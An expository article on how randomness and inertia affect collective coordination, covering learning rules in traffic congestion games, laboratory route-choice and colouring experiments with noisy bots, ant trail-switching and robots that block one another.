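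The economist Lawrence Blume worked out the long-run behaviour in 1993. As the lecture slides *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* set out, the crowd spends a share of its time in each arrangement proportional to exp(−potential/T). The formula holds because a driver's gain from a switch equals the fall in the potential. With these shares, switches between any two arrangements that differ in one driver's route happen equally often in both directions.

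For the three drivers, the potential is lowest when one is on the narrow road and two are on the wide road. If they all tossed coins, they would split this way 37.5% of the time. With log-linear learning, the share is 63% at a temperature of 20 minutes, 79% at 10 and 94% at 5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

When a game has several equilibria, the rule therefore favours the one with the lowest potential. On parallel roads, however, the equilibria often all have the same potential. Marden proves that they all put the same number of cars on each road if every driver can use every road, extra traffic never makes a road faster, and at least one equilibrium is strict, meaning that any driver who switched roads alone would be worse off.

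The choice matters when an option improves as more people use it, which the definition of a congestion game allows. Suppose two commuters can each drive, which takes 30 minutes, or take a bus that runs more often when more people use it. Including the wait, the bus trip takes 40 minutes if one of them rides and 10 minutes if both do. Both driving is an equilibrium with a potential of 60, and both taking the bus is an equilibrium with a potential of 50. To get from the first to the second, one of them has to take the 40-minute bus trip while the other still drives.

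| Temperature | Share of time both take the bus in the long run | Average wait if both start by driving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 85% | 18 days |
| 2 min | 99.3% | 300 days |
| 1 min | 99.995% | 44,000 days, or about 120 years |

Lowering the temperature T makes the better outcome more certain in the long run, but that outcome takes longer to reach. The time needed grows roughly as exp(10/T), because the first person to try the bus loses 10 minutes.

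The worse equilibrium can also have the lowest potential. If the bus took 25 minutes instead of 10 with two passengers, both commuters would still be better off on it and neither would want to leave. But the potential would be 65 when both take the bus and 60 when both drive, so under log-linear learning at low temperatures, they would both drive almost all the time.

If each extra driver adds the same delay to a road, the arrangement with the lowest potential has a total travel time at most twice the best possible. This is because the potential of any arrangement is between half its total travel time and the full total. The lowest-potential arrangement therefore has a total at most twice its potential, and its potential is at most that of the best arrangement, which is at most the best possible total. The bound is tighter for very large crowds. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in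 *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, cite a limit of 4/3 times the best possible total for the worst equilibrium when travel times rise linearly with traffic.

Blume's formula depends on drivers reconsidering one at a time. Suppose both drivers on the identical roads reconsider every day, and each picks the road that would have been better yesterday with probability 0.99. Two drivers on the same road then separate only if exactly one makes a mistake, which has probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01. Two drivers on different roads end up together with the same probability. They therefore share a road on half of all days, as they would if they tossed coins, and lowering the temperature doesn't change this. If each driver instead reconsiders with probability 1/2 each day and otherwise keeps yesterday's road, they are on different roads 98% of the time. Marden and Shamma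 (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, examine how far the rule's assumptions, including this one, can be relaxed.

Later work reduces what drivers must know. *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) surveys a 2007 version in which the reviewing driver compares the current route with only one randomly chosen alternative, and a 2011 proof that the original rule also works with noisy measurements of travel time.

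### Two networks that respond differently to randomness

Reaching equilibrium is not always good for drivers as a group. The standard example is the Braess network, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Drivers can take an upper or a lower route. Each route has one link that always takes 1 minute and one that takes x minutes when a share x of all drivers uses it. A shortcut that takes no time connects the two routes, so drivers can use both variable links and avoid both fixed ones.

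The shortcut is never slower than the other two routes, so at equilibrium everyone takes it, and each trip takes 1 + 1 = 2 minutes. If nobody took it and drivers split evenly between the upper and lower routes, each trip would take 1.5 minutes.

Let q be the share of drivers on the shortcut, with the rest split evenly. Each congestible link then carries a share (1 + q)/2 of the drivers, and the average trip takes

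2 × [(1 + q)/2]² + (1 − q) = 1.5 + q²/2.

If all drivers choose among the three routes at random, q is 1/3 and the average travel time is 14/9, or about 1.56 minutes, which is much better than the 2 minutes that result when drivers respond perfectly to traffic. But random choice isn't an equilibrium, because the shortcut takes 4/3 minutes and the other routes take 5/3. Each driver therefore gains by always taking the shortcut, and if all of them do, the average returns to 2 minutes.

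Two parallel roads can give the opposite result. Suppose the first takes 0.2x minutes when a share x of drivers uses it and the second takes 0.8(1 − x). The times are equal at x = 0.8, where every trip takes 0.16 minutes. The average trip takes

0.2x² + 0.8(1 − x)² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)²,

so the equilibrium is also the best possible split. If drivers toss fair coins, x is 0.5 and the average rises to 0.25 minutes, which is 56% more.

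The table shows what happens in a large crowd when some drivers choose at random, assuming the others settle on the routes that are fastest for them.

| Share of choices made at random | Braess network | Two unequal roads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 min | 0.160 min |
| 10% | 1.94 min | 0.160 min |
| 50% | 1.72 min | 0.163 min |
| 100% | 1.56 min | 0.250 min |

On the unequal roads, as in the previous section, the other drivers offset a moderate amount of randomness. In the Braess network they can't undo its benefit, because they are all already on the shortcut.

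Random choice helps in the Braess network because it keeps some drivers off the shortcut, where each would save time but delay more people than before. It hurts on the unequal roads because it keeps some drivers from leaving the slower road for the faster one, which would save them time and also reduce total travel time.

Lowering the temperature in log-linear learning therefore moves the Braess network towards its worst outcome, because the potential is lowest when everyone takes the shortcut. Carissimo and colleagues mention earlier work in which computer agents that learned by trial and error did significantly better in this network than fully rational ones. They improve on this result by choosing which recommendations the agents see while learning.

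A toll can remove the conflict without any randomness. Each of the k drivers on a road pays (k − 1) × [c(k) − c(k − 1)], where c(k) is the travel time with k drivers, so the toll equals the delay that the driver imposes on the others. When the cost of a trip includes the toll, the potential equals the total travel time, and the arrangement with the lowest potential is also the fastest overall. When Marden added these tolls to his ten-road simulation, the drivers settled at a lower total travel time.

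### Learning only from one's own trips

The rules so far require drivers to know how long the other routes would have taken. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, study drivers who know only their own travel times. Each driver keeps an estimated travel time for every route and chooses a route with probability proportional to exp(−estimate/T). The driver then moves the estimate for the chosen route part of the way towards the time just experienced and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The weight on new experience shrinks over time, for example as 1/n on day n.

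They proved that if choices are random enough, the estimates converge with probability one to a single resting point, whatever the starting estimates. Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, state the condition. For drivers with the same temperature, it is

[(N − 1)/T] × D < 2,

where N is the number of drivers and D is the largest delay that one extra driver can add to a route. On the two identical roads, D is 80/N minutes, so T must be above 39.2 minutes for 50 drivers and 40 minutes for a very large crowd. Drivers at a temperature of 40 minutes who believe that one road is 10 minutes faster still take the slower one 44% of the time. The guarantee covers only drivers who are close to tossing coins.

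Less randomness can produce a better result. With two drivers on these roads, the condition requires T above 20 minutes. At the resting point, each driver then chooses either road with equal probability, so they share a road on half of days on average. Dumett and Cominetti proved that games with two drivers and two routes have one, two or three resting points, and that the averaged version of the learning process reaches one of them from almost every start. If the drivers are identical, the symmetric resting point becomes unstable when the temperature T is low enough, and two stable ones appear in which the drivers behave differently. At T = 10 minutes, each driver would take a favourite road on 98% of days, and they would share a road on only about 4%. Which road each prefers depends on how the learning started.

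Marden and colleagues proposed a rule that has no temperature parameter and is designed to reach an exact equilibrium. Each driver has a usual route and remembers how long it last took. With a small probability ε, the driver tries a random route and makes it the usual one if the trip was faster. They proved that, if ε is small enough, the drivers are in equilibrium on any sufficiently late day with a probability as close to one as desired.

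The rule was tested on a Braess network with 1,000 vehicles and ε = 0.25%. Over 10,000 rounds, traffic approached the equilibrium in which everyone takes the shortcut, with a total travel time of 2,000. With tolls, it approached the best split, and the total fell to about 1,500.

Experiments help drivers find an equilibrium but also disturb it. For nine rounds out of ten to pass without any of 1,000 drivers experimenting, each driver can experiment only about once in 9,500 rounds.

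### Delays that fluctuate

Real travel times also vary with weather and accidents, so a good road can sometimes be slow. Marden and colleagues handle this by having each driver keep a usual route for a long phase, occasionally try others, and compare average times at the end. A driver considers switching only if another route was better by a set margin, and even then stays put with a fixed probability. If the random part of the delays averages out to zero and the phases are long enough, the drivers are again almost always in equilibrium. Because of this inertia, they also don't need to start their phases on the same day.

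The phases may have to be extremely long. At the even split of 50 drivers, switching roads adds 1.6 minutes to a driver's trip. If travel times vary randomly by 10 minutes from day to day, a driver needs about 300 trips on each road to detect that difference. A driver who tries the other road on 1% of days would need about 85 years.

In *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009) model drivers who respond continuously to fluctuating delays instead of waiting for averages. If every driver's route is strictly the fastest at equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable however large the fluctuations are, meaning that traffic close to it tends to return. At an equilibrium that spreads traffic over several routes, drivers are indifferent between those routes, so random delays keep shifting them between routes and traffic never settles. In networks such as two parallel roads,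 traffic still stays near this equilibrium on average over a long time if drivers are patient enough.

*Fast Routing under Uncertainty* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) compares how quickly different methods could bring a navigation app's recommendations to equilibrium. The multiplicative weights rule from the previous section can swing or become chaotic with a fixed learning rate, but if the rate shrinks over time, the error falls roughly as 1/√n after n rounds, whether or not delays fluctuate. When delays are fixed, faster methods reach an error of order 1/n², so halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many rounds instead of four times. But these methods may not converge at all when delays are random. Vu and colleagues designed a method that achieves the best rate in both situations without advance information about whether delays are random.

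For multiplicative weights, their guarantee applies to the average of all recommendations so far, which they note is not the same as the recommendation drivers receive on a given day.

### Speed and changing conditions

A theorem that a crowd settles with probability one doesn't limit how long that takes. In Marden's proof, one driver must switch while all others who want to switch stay put. With 100 drivers who each switch with probability 0.5, the chance of this on a given day could be as low as one in 10^30. This is a worst case, since drivers already on their best road don't move. His simulated crowd settled in fewer than 200 days. Marden writes that the proof suggests settling time grows exponentially with the number of players and routes, and he cites evidence that this may be a general limit on learning without central control.

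The proofs also assume that the network stays the same. Suppose 50 drivers with full memory have split evenly between the two identical roads for 1,000 days, and roadworks then add 20 minutes to the first. Each driver on that road would now save 18.4 minutes by switching, but switching would have added 1.6 minutes on each of the previous 1,000 days, so it takes 87 days for the new experience to outweigh the old. If drivers instead give each new day a 3% weight, as in Marden's simulation, it takes three days.

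All 25 drivers on the first road have the same record, so they all want to switch roads on the same morning. About six need to switch. If each switches with probability 0.5, about 12 or 13 do, and the second road becomes the slower one.

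## Laboratory experiments with people

Real people may be less uniform than the drivers in the proofs. Economists and physicists have tested this by paying small groups to make the same choice hundreds of times. In most of these experiments the researchers recorded how much people varied, but this cannot show that the variation kept the roads balanced. In one large experiment the researchers added the noise themselves, but the task was a colouring puzzle rather than route choice.

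### Eighteen commuters

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. A trip took 6 + 2M on the main road and 12 + 3S on the side road, where M and S are the numbers of people on each. In each round, a person earned 40 minus their travel time. Having 12 people on the main road and six on the side road is an equilibrium, because both trips take 30 and anyone who switched alone would need 33 on the side road or 32 on the main road.

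Six of the twelve groups learned only the time on the road they had taken, and the other six learned the times on both roads. The table compares the groups with two benchmarks. The mean travel times follow from the formulas above.

| Pattern | Mean number on side road | Standard deviation | Road changes per round | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same six people always take the side road | 6 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
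| People who learned only their own time | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 | 30.9 |
| People who learned both times | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 | 30.8 |
| Everyone randomises with the equilibrium probability | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 | 31.2 |

The average loads were almost exactly right, but the number of people on the side road kept fluctuating until the last round in all 12 groups. People still did slightly better than if they had randomised independently. Volatility was about 0.7 in the first condition and 0.6 in the second, compared with 0.87 under independent randomising.

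These groups therefore show no sign of the synchronisation that noise is supposed to break up. But the low volatility does not prove that people were coordinating, because lasting differences between people also make the total steadier. Four of the 216 participants never changed roads.

Shared news makes simulated agents overshoot, but in this experiment the groups that received more of it fluctuated slightly less. Selten and colleagues suggest that people who saw only their own travel time sometimes took the other road just to check its travel time. For the group, these trips amount to a kind of random action, and people with more information had less need to make them.

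In every group, people who changed roads more often tended to earn less, and the link was stronger among people who saw the travel times on both roads. Groups with more road changes also had larger fluctuations. Selten and colleagues conclude that attempts to earn more by switching failed on average. Part of the link could run the other way, because a string of slow trips gives people more reason to switch.

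### Opposite responses to a bad day

Suppose 15 people take the main road and three take the side road. The main road then has a travel time of 36 and a payoff of 4, while the side road has a travel time of 21 and a payoff of 19. Most people would expect drivers on the main road to leave it, which Selten and colleagues call the direct response. Some people instead gave the contrary response, staying after a bad round because they expected others to leave and switching after a good one because they expected others to arrive.

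They measured each person's tendency with a number between −1 and +1, called the Yule coefficient. For each person, they counted changes and stays after payoffs below 10, the equilibrium payoff, and after payoffs above 10. If someone changed 30 times and stayed 60 times after bad rounds, and changed 10 times and stayed 80 times after good ones, the coefficient is

(30 × 80 − 10 × 60) / (30 × 80 + 10 × 60) = 0.6.

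Selten and colleagues classed people scoring above 0.5 as direct responders (44%) and those scoring below −0.5 as contrary responders (14%). The remaining 42% were neither.

A contrary responder moves in the opposite direction to the direct responders, so a mixture of the two dampens the group's reaction to an imbalance. This may be why the groups did not rush from road to road. But Selten and colleagues did not control the mixture, so they could not compare a group of direct responders with a mixed one.

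Selten and colleagues did show that the two responses could arise from chance. In their simulation, 18 identical players chose at random among four strategies: main road, side road, direct and contrary. Each payoff made the strategy that earned it more likely to be chosen again, much as in Whitehead's urns. The players' behaviour diverged as they learned, and the simulated groups matched the real ones on six measures, including the size of the fluctuations. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tried 12,100 combinations of starting values and found only one that worked.

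### Why players kept switching

In *Volatile Decision Dynamics* (2001), Helbing, Schönhof and Kern wanted to explain why people keep changing roads after their group has reached equilibrium. In groups of nine, each player chose between two options. Option 1 paid 34 points minus 4 for each person who chose it, and option 2 paid 28 minus 6 for each. Both paid 10 when six people chose option 1 and three chose option 2. The players did not know these formulas, or even that crowding lowered the payoff.

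One group played five conditions in a row, for 500 rounds each, and Helbing and colleagues then repeated single conditions with other people. The first two conditions gave the same feedback as in the Bonn experiment. In the third, players saw their own payoff and what they would have earned by switching, including the effect of their own arrival on the other option. At equilibrium, a player in the second condition sees that both options paid 10 and has no reason to prefer either. In the third, players see that switching would have paid 4 if they were on option 1 and 6 if they were on option 2.

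The third condition raised average payoffs over the first by three times as much as the second did, and players switched less often than in the first. The lowest earner in the third condition made more than the highest earner in the first. Helbing and colleagues had shown players the true cost of a switch, and the players chose to stay put without any imposed inertia.

Some switching remained even then, and it came in bursts. After a calm period in which nobody moved, one player would switch, apparently hoping for an above-average payoff. This changed the payoffs, others responded, and more people moved than the imbalance required. A few players profited by switching often, but on average those who switched earned less than those who stayed. The calm periods grew longer as the game went on.

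The players also learned to switch least when the split was at equilibrium and more often when it was far away. Unlike drivers with a fixed probability of switching, they adjusted theirs to the imbalance, without communicating. Whatever the previous split, about two-thirds of choices went to option 1, so the expected next split was always close to six and three.

### Recommendations, with and without errors

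In the last two conditions, the payoff of option 1 rose and fell every 50 rounds, which shifted the equilibrium. Players in the fourth condition, who had no help, coped surprisingly well but switched about as often as those in the second. In the fifth condition, the computer gave each player a personal recommendation. If four people had chosen option 1 and the next equilibrium required six, it advised two of the other five to move and everyone else to stay.

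Of the five conditions, the one with recommendations produced the least unnecessary switching, and the group followed the moving equilibrium closely. Random inertia also moves only part of the crowd, but the number who move is random, whereas the recommendations moved the right number if people followed them.

People followed about 92% of the recommendations to stay on their route. They were more sceptical of recommendations to move, which was partly justified, since those who moved still earned less on average than those who stayed. When Helbing and colleagues charged for recommendations, few players bought them. The advice then became less reliable, and the whole group did worse.

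Helbing and colleagues also put errors into the advice, one of the few times experimenters have deliberately added randomness to a route-choice task. In one part of the game the computer always advised one person too many to move, and in another part two too few. In other parts the number was randomly too high or too low, by one or by two. Random errors reduced people's willingness to move on request more than constant errors of the same size did. The group still stayed close to equilibrium, because people followed the advice only as far as it helped them.

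This noise was in advice that all the players received, and they could learn to discount it. The result is therefore more relevant to faulty navigation services than to drivers who choose at random.

### Random exploration at a laboratory bar

Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018), in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, tested the El Farol problem with 240 students at a Spanish university, in 24 groups of ten that each played 150 rounds. In one version, players earned 400 points for staying out. If they entered, they earned 800 if at most six people did so and nothing if more did. Players learned the attendance after each round. Other versions had higher stakes or a payoff that first rose and then fell with attendance, but the capacity was always six.

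In the version with payoffs of 400 and 800, each of the ten players enters with probability 60.7% in the symmetric equilibrium. Players entered 62.4% of the time. Across all versions, entry rates were between 62% and 68%, and in 16 of the 24 groups they did not differ significantly from equilibrium.

Kirman and colleagues compared two explanations. In the exploration model, people accept some randomness so that they keep learning about both options. The probability of entering is

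1 / (1 + exp(−λ × gain)),

where the gain is the expected payoff from entering minus the payoff from staying out. This is the formula of the thermal minority game with a temperature of 1/λ, so λ = 0 means tossing a fair coin.

In the rival model, impulse balance equilibrium, people feel drawn after each round to the option that would have paid more. They settle on the probability of entering at which the pull towards entering balances the pull towards staying out, which is strengthened by a weight κ.

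The exploration model fits poorly if all players are assumed to be alike. The version above then allows entry rates only between 50% (λ = 0) and 60.7% (infinite λ). The observed 62.4% is outside this range and requires a negative λ, which would mean that people preferred the option that paid less. In groups close to equilibrium, the data hardly constrained λ, and one group's 95% interval ran from about −81,000 to 82,000. Kirman and colleagues interpret the many estimates that do not differ significantly from zero as maximal exploration, but intervals this wide are better read as uninformative. The estimates of κ were much more stable, between 1.8 and 3.7 in every group.

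When Kirman and colleagues allowed players to differ, the ranking of the exploration and impulse models reversed. Estimates of λ were positive and similar in all 24 groups, but some estimates of κ became negative, which makes no sense. A test of each model's fit to the behaviour of all ten players rejected the exploration model in 17 groups and the impulse model in all 24. They later allowed for clusters of similar players and came to prefer the impulse model.

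Random exploration may therefore explain how people behave at a crowded bar, but it is no better established than its rival. Average entry was below equilibrium in all three high-stakes versions, which gives random exploration some support, because randomness would pull entry towards 50%. Both models concern how often people enter, and neither explains how much attendance swings from round to round, which matters more here.

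### Why observed variability is not enough

People in all these experiments kept changing their choices, while their groups stayed close to equilibrium on average. The switching may not have caused this balance, which could also come from lasting differences between people, from contrary responders or from players learning when to stay. Separating these causes would require changing how randomly or stubbornly people choose while holding everything else constant. Selten and colleagues and Helbing and colleagues instead changed the information, and Kirman and colleagues changed the payoffs.

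*Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) has the same limitation. It uses data from an experiment in which 15 people chose between an expressway and a local road for 160 rounds. At least six of them substantially changed their pattern of choices, but the experimenters did not induce these changes.

*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) fits a learning model to laboratory choices on a network like Braess's, where one link usually had a travel cost of 1 but had a cost of 20 in a fifth of rounds. The model reproduced most of the daily variation when people had to commit to a route in advance, but missed part of it when they received information on the way. The conditions differed in what people knew, as in Bonn. Ezaki and colleagues also put 240 people on their two roads. They kept anyone who missed a deadline on the previous road, but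 this forced inertia was the same for every group.

The existing route-choice experiments indirectly test whether random switching or inertia works better. People switched less when they could see both travel times, which removed a reason to explore, and when they could see how a switch would actually change their travel time, which removed a reason to move. In both cases the loads became steadier. This favours inertia over random switching in groups of 9 to 18, but it is weak evidence about crowds of thousands, where independent switches would cancel out.

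### Bots that make mistakes

Shirado and Christakis (2017) added noise in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They recruited 4,000 people online and formed 230 networks with 20 positions each. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time, but saw only the colours of their neighbours in the network. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two neighbours matched. All players earned a bonus that shrank with time, and they received nothing from it if the group failed.

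Players who only try to avoid their neighbours' colours can get stuck. If a player has three neighbours, one of each colour, any choice clashes with one of them. If that neighbour is in the same position, neither can improve matters, even though the network as a whole has a solution. To reach it, somebody has to make things temporarily worse. Of 30 groups made up only of people, 20 finished in time, and the median time was 232 seconds.

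In 180 other groups, three programs, or bots, replaced three of the people. Each bot chose a colour every 1.5 seconds. Some bots always chose the colour that was least common among their neighbours. Others picked one of the three colours at random in 10% or 30% of their decisions and otherwise followed the same rule. Shirado and Christakis placed the bots in the positions with the most connections, in those with the fewest, or at random. The other players did not know that bots were taking part.

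Each cell of the table shows how many of 20 groups finished and the median time. A median of 300 seconds means that most groups ran out of time.

| Position of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 12 groups, 171 s | 17 groups, 103 s | 10 groups, 298 s |
| Least connected | 10 groups, 267 s | 13 groups, 159 s | 14 groups, 71 s |
| Random | 9 groups, 300 s | 11 groups, 269 s | 10 groups, 297 s |

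Only the groups that had bots with 10% noise in the most connected positions were significantly faster than the all-human groups, with a median solution time 56% shorter. The bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions. If the bots made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time, but across nine comparisons the chance of at least one such result is about one in eight. The evidence is stronger after adjusting for the difficulty of each network, which lowers the 1.5% to 0.5%.

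Shirado and Christakis list every solution time in their supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*. With 30% noise in the least connected positions, 12 of 20 groups finished within 90 seconds, compared with five of the 30 all-human groups. But six of the 20 never finished, and the overall difference from the all-human groups was not significant. Twenty groups per condition are too few to establish that only the middle level of noise in central positions works.

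### How a little noise spread

The bots changed how people played with each other. Without bots, people made a locally bad choice in about 4% of the decisions where they could have. Well-connected bots that never chose at random made the people around them less random too. These groups had fewer clashes, but the clashes that no single player could resolve lasted longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time shortened those deadlocks but created more clashes across the network. Bots that did so 10% of the time reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the deadlocks. They made well-connected people more random and those at the edge of the network less random.

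Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier, even though moderate noise helped them. In a further experiment with 340 people, Shirado and Christakis labelled the bots. Solutions seemed to take somewhat longer than with hidden bots, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Observations of the 30 all-human groups suggested the same conclusion. Groups were most likely to finish when their three best-connected players made a moderate number of locally bad choices. On its own, this would have been as ambiguous as the route-choice data, since people may make more such choices because a puzzle is hard. The experiments with bots settled the direction of cause because the bots' error rate was set in advance.

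Stubbornness worked as well as noise when the fixed colours came from a known solution. In 20 further groups, three well-connected positions kept such colours throughout. Eighteen groups finished, with a median time of 133 seconds, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with 10% noise. But choosing those colours required solving the puzzle first. In simulations, fixing three colours at random made the network unsolvable 62% of the time.

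In a later game about cooperation, bots that used information about players' behaviour also did better than random ones. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, found that bots offering people random changes of partner kept cooperation steady, while bots offering to cut ties with uncooperative partners raised it from 60% to 79%.

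### How far the colour game resembles choosing a road

The two tasks share a mathematical structure. If two neighbours each lose a point when they choose the same colour, the puzzle becomes a congestion game. A player who reduces their own clashes by one also reduces the network's total by one, so the number of clashes is a potential. The bots' noise moves players out of a poor equilibrium, just as random choice eventually moves the two commuters in the earlier example from their cars to the bus.

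The colour game is good evidence that noise can free a group from a deadlock, but it did not test whether noise stops a crowd from overshooting. Players moved whenever they liked and each saw a different set of neighbours, so little synchronised them. A choice between two identical roads has no poor equilibrium to escape, and the danger is overshooting.

The colour game also ended as soon as a group succeeded, so noise could never spoil a finished solution. Three bots with 10% noise together pick a random colour about once every five seconds, and two-thirds of those picks change a bot's colour. If the game had continued, the bots would have kept disturbing the solution, just as noise in route choice affects commuters every day.

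The incentives differ too, as the economist Simon Gächter suggests in a commentary on the experiment, *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (2017). He compares the experiment with a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Models in which players make occasional mistakes predict that they will end up hunting rabbits, and large groups do so in experiments. He proposes combining the colour game with individual rewards, because people may then refuse to leave a choice that is best for themselves. A player who took a clashing colour lost money only if this delayed the whole group, but a driver who tries the slower road arrives late.

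## Experiments with ants, robots and vehicles

Ant colonies can get stuck on a bad choice, much as the players of the colour game did. Ants from one nest share their food, so an ant that tries the worse path loses no private reward, and Gächter's worry about selfish players doesn't apply. Ants make mistakes naturally, while engineers can set a robot's randomness to any level. In one study of cars following one another in a line, variation between drivers seems to steady the traffic, but in another, random error breaks it up.

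### How a trail locks in

An ant that finds food lays a scent called pheromone on its way home. The scent attracts other ants, which add their own. A trail therefore becomes more attractive as more ants use it, unlike a road, which gets slower with traffic. When Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with two branches to the same food, the ants used both at first and then settled on one. This also happens in a simple model where each ant picks a branch with probability proportional to the square of the amount of scent on it. If 60% of the scent is on the left branch, 69% of the ants go left. Once their scent has replaced the old scent, 83% go left, and after the next replacement 96% do.

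In *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments* (2009), Audrey Dussutour, Madeleine Beekman and colleagues tested how ants respond when the better path changes. Weinstein and Pavlic describe the three-hour experiment in *Noise and Function* (2016). Colonies of big-headed ants started at the foot of a Y-shaped bridge with one short and one long branch. For the first hour, both branches led to equally good food, and the colony concentrated on the short one. For the second hour, the short branch no longer led to food. Its trail faded, and the ants moved to the long branch.

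In the third hour the short branch led to food again. The standard model of trail-laying predicts that the colony will ignore the short branch, because every ant follows the strong trail on the long one, but the colony found it again and went back to using it. In earlier experiments, black garden ants had failed to switch when a better source appeared.

Dussutour and colleagues noticed that a minority of ants kept taking the branch with less scent. They added this to the standard model as an error level, a small chance that an ant makes the "wrong" choice. When the surroundings stayed the same, small errors hardly affected how fast or how accurately the model colony chose. At particular error levels, the model colony also switched branches as the real ants did.

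A simplified version of their model, constructed here, shows how errors can keep a colony from staying locked into one branch. Ants follow the square rule, each trip on the short branch leaves 1.5 times as much scent as a trip on the long one, and a fixed fraction of ants take the branch they would not have chosen. The table gives the share of a very large colony that ends up on the short branch.

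| Ants that take the opposite branch | Colony starts on the long branch | Colony starts on the short branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 6% | 95% |
| 15% | 84% | 84% |
| 25% | 72% | 72% |

Without errors, no ant ever lays scent on the reopened branch. With 5% errors, a few ants lay scent there, but too few for their trail to catch up. Above about 10%, the colony can no longer stay on the long branch, and further errors only send ants the wrong way.

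A real colony is finite, so a chance run of errors can make it switch food sources at a lower error rate, after a random wait. Weinstein and Pavlic explain that the error level sets the typical length of this wait, and that the colony follows its surroundings best when the wait matches the pace at which food sources change. Physicists call this stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise lets a system respond to a signal that would otherwise be too weak to move it.

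### Why this differs from congestion

Suppose two branches are equally good and one has slightly more than half of the scent. Under the square rule, this small lead doubles each time new scent replaces the old. On the two identical roads, drivers with a reaction strength of a = 12 also double a small lead, but it switches to the other road each morning because they avoid the one that was crowded. A moderate number of independent errors weakens both reactions, so the ants concentrate less on one branch and the drivers swing less between roads.

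Drivers who overshoot visibly keep switching routes, while an error-free colony on the wrong branch looks steady but cannot recover after a change.

In the simplified model, once more than a quarter of the ants take the opposite branch by mistake, an early lead on one of two equal branches no longer grows and the colony never forms a main trail. This is a failure for the ants, but drivers choosing between two equal roads want an even split.

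### Whether the errors are the cause

Dussutour and colleagues changed the food supply in their experiment but varied the error level only in their model. The experiment therefore shows that the colonies were flexible and that the ants made errors, but not that more accurate ants would have stayed on the long branch.

Weinstein and Pavlic also compare two species. Food changes more often where big-headed ants live than where black garden ants do, so natural selection may have given big-headed ants a higher error rate. The two species differ in other ways too, which limits the comparison. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, a review, credits Deneubourg and colleagues with arguing, before the experiment, that lost ants may discover better food, so there could be an optimal error level.

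*Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) attributes colonies' flexibility to crowding, rather than to error as Dussutour and colleagues did. The study used black garden ants, the species that had failed to switch, and found in both experiments and a simulation that crowding at the feeders kept colonies flexible even when recruitment was strong. With constant food, crowding also stopped the colony from favouring one feeder, and the ants spread out equally.

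*Diverse Stochasticity Leads a Colony of Ants to Optimal Foraging* (2018) found that simulated colonies foraged best with a mixture of ants that followed the trail almost exactly and ants that often strayed. The exact ants keep using the current trail while the others look for something better.

The benefit of noise isn't specific to ants. Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki (2017) modelled a slime mould, a single-celled organism that connects food sources with tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and so carry still more, just as busy ant trails attract more ants. The organism avoids light, and in the model it chooses between two equally long paths under lights that switch on and off. With a well-chosen noise level it correctly preferred the path that was dark for longer, but with little or no noise it could not. Their study is theoretical, though they proposed a matching laboratory experiment.

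### Robots that block one another

Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, could set the level of randomness themselves. Each of their robots drives to a random point in a square arena and receives a new destination when it arrives. It stops whenever another robot is inside a 120-degree cone in front of it, but can still turn on the spot. At every step it draws a new heading at random around the direction of its goal. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that heading in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees).

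Without noise, two robots that meet head-on stay stuck forever, because each keeps facing its goal. Neither can move until one of them turns by more than 60 degrees. More noise makes this happen sooner, but it lengthens every trip by a factor of about exp(σ²/2). The table applies the formulas of Liu and colleagues to their simulated robots, which draw a new heading about once a second.

| Noise level σ | Trip length compared with a straight line | Average time for a head-on pair to get free |
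|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 times | 5 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.13 times | 14 seconds |
| 1 | 1.65 times | 2 seconds |
| 1.5 | 3.1 times | 1.4 seconds |

In the simulations, a little noise broke up small clusters of robots, but larger, rounder ones survived. At somewhat higher noise, nearly all the robots ended up in one jam, and the team reached almost no goals. A robot at the edge of such a jam typically has to turn about 105 degrees away from its goal to get around it. Above a critical noise level, even this jam broke up.

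Liu and colleagues estimated the critical noise level, σ, by finding the value at which a free robot takes as long to run into the jam as a stuck robot takes to leave it. This level rises with the number of robots. In an arena 40 metres across, the formula gives a critical σ of about 0.8 for 16 robots, 1.0 for 32 and 1.45 for 64. These figures are somewhat high because the formula overstates how hard it is to leave the jam.

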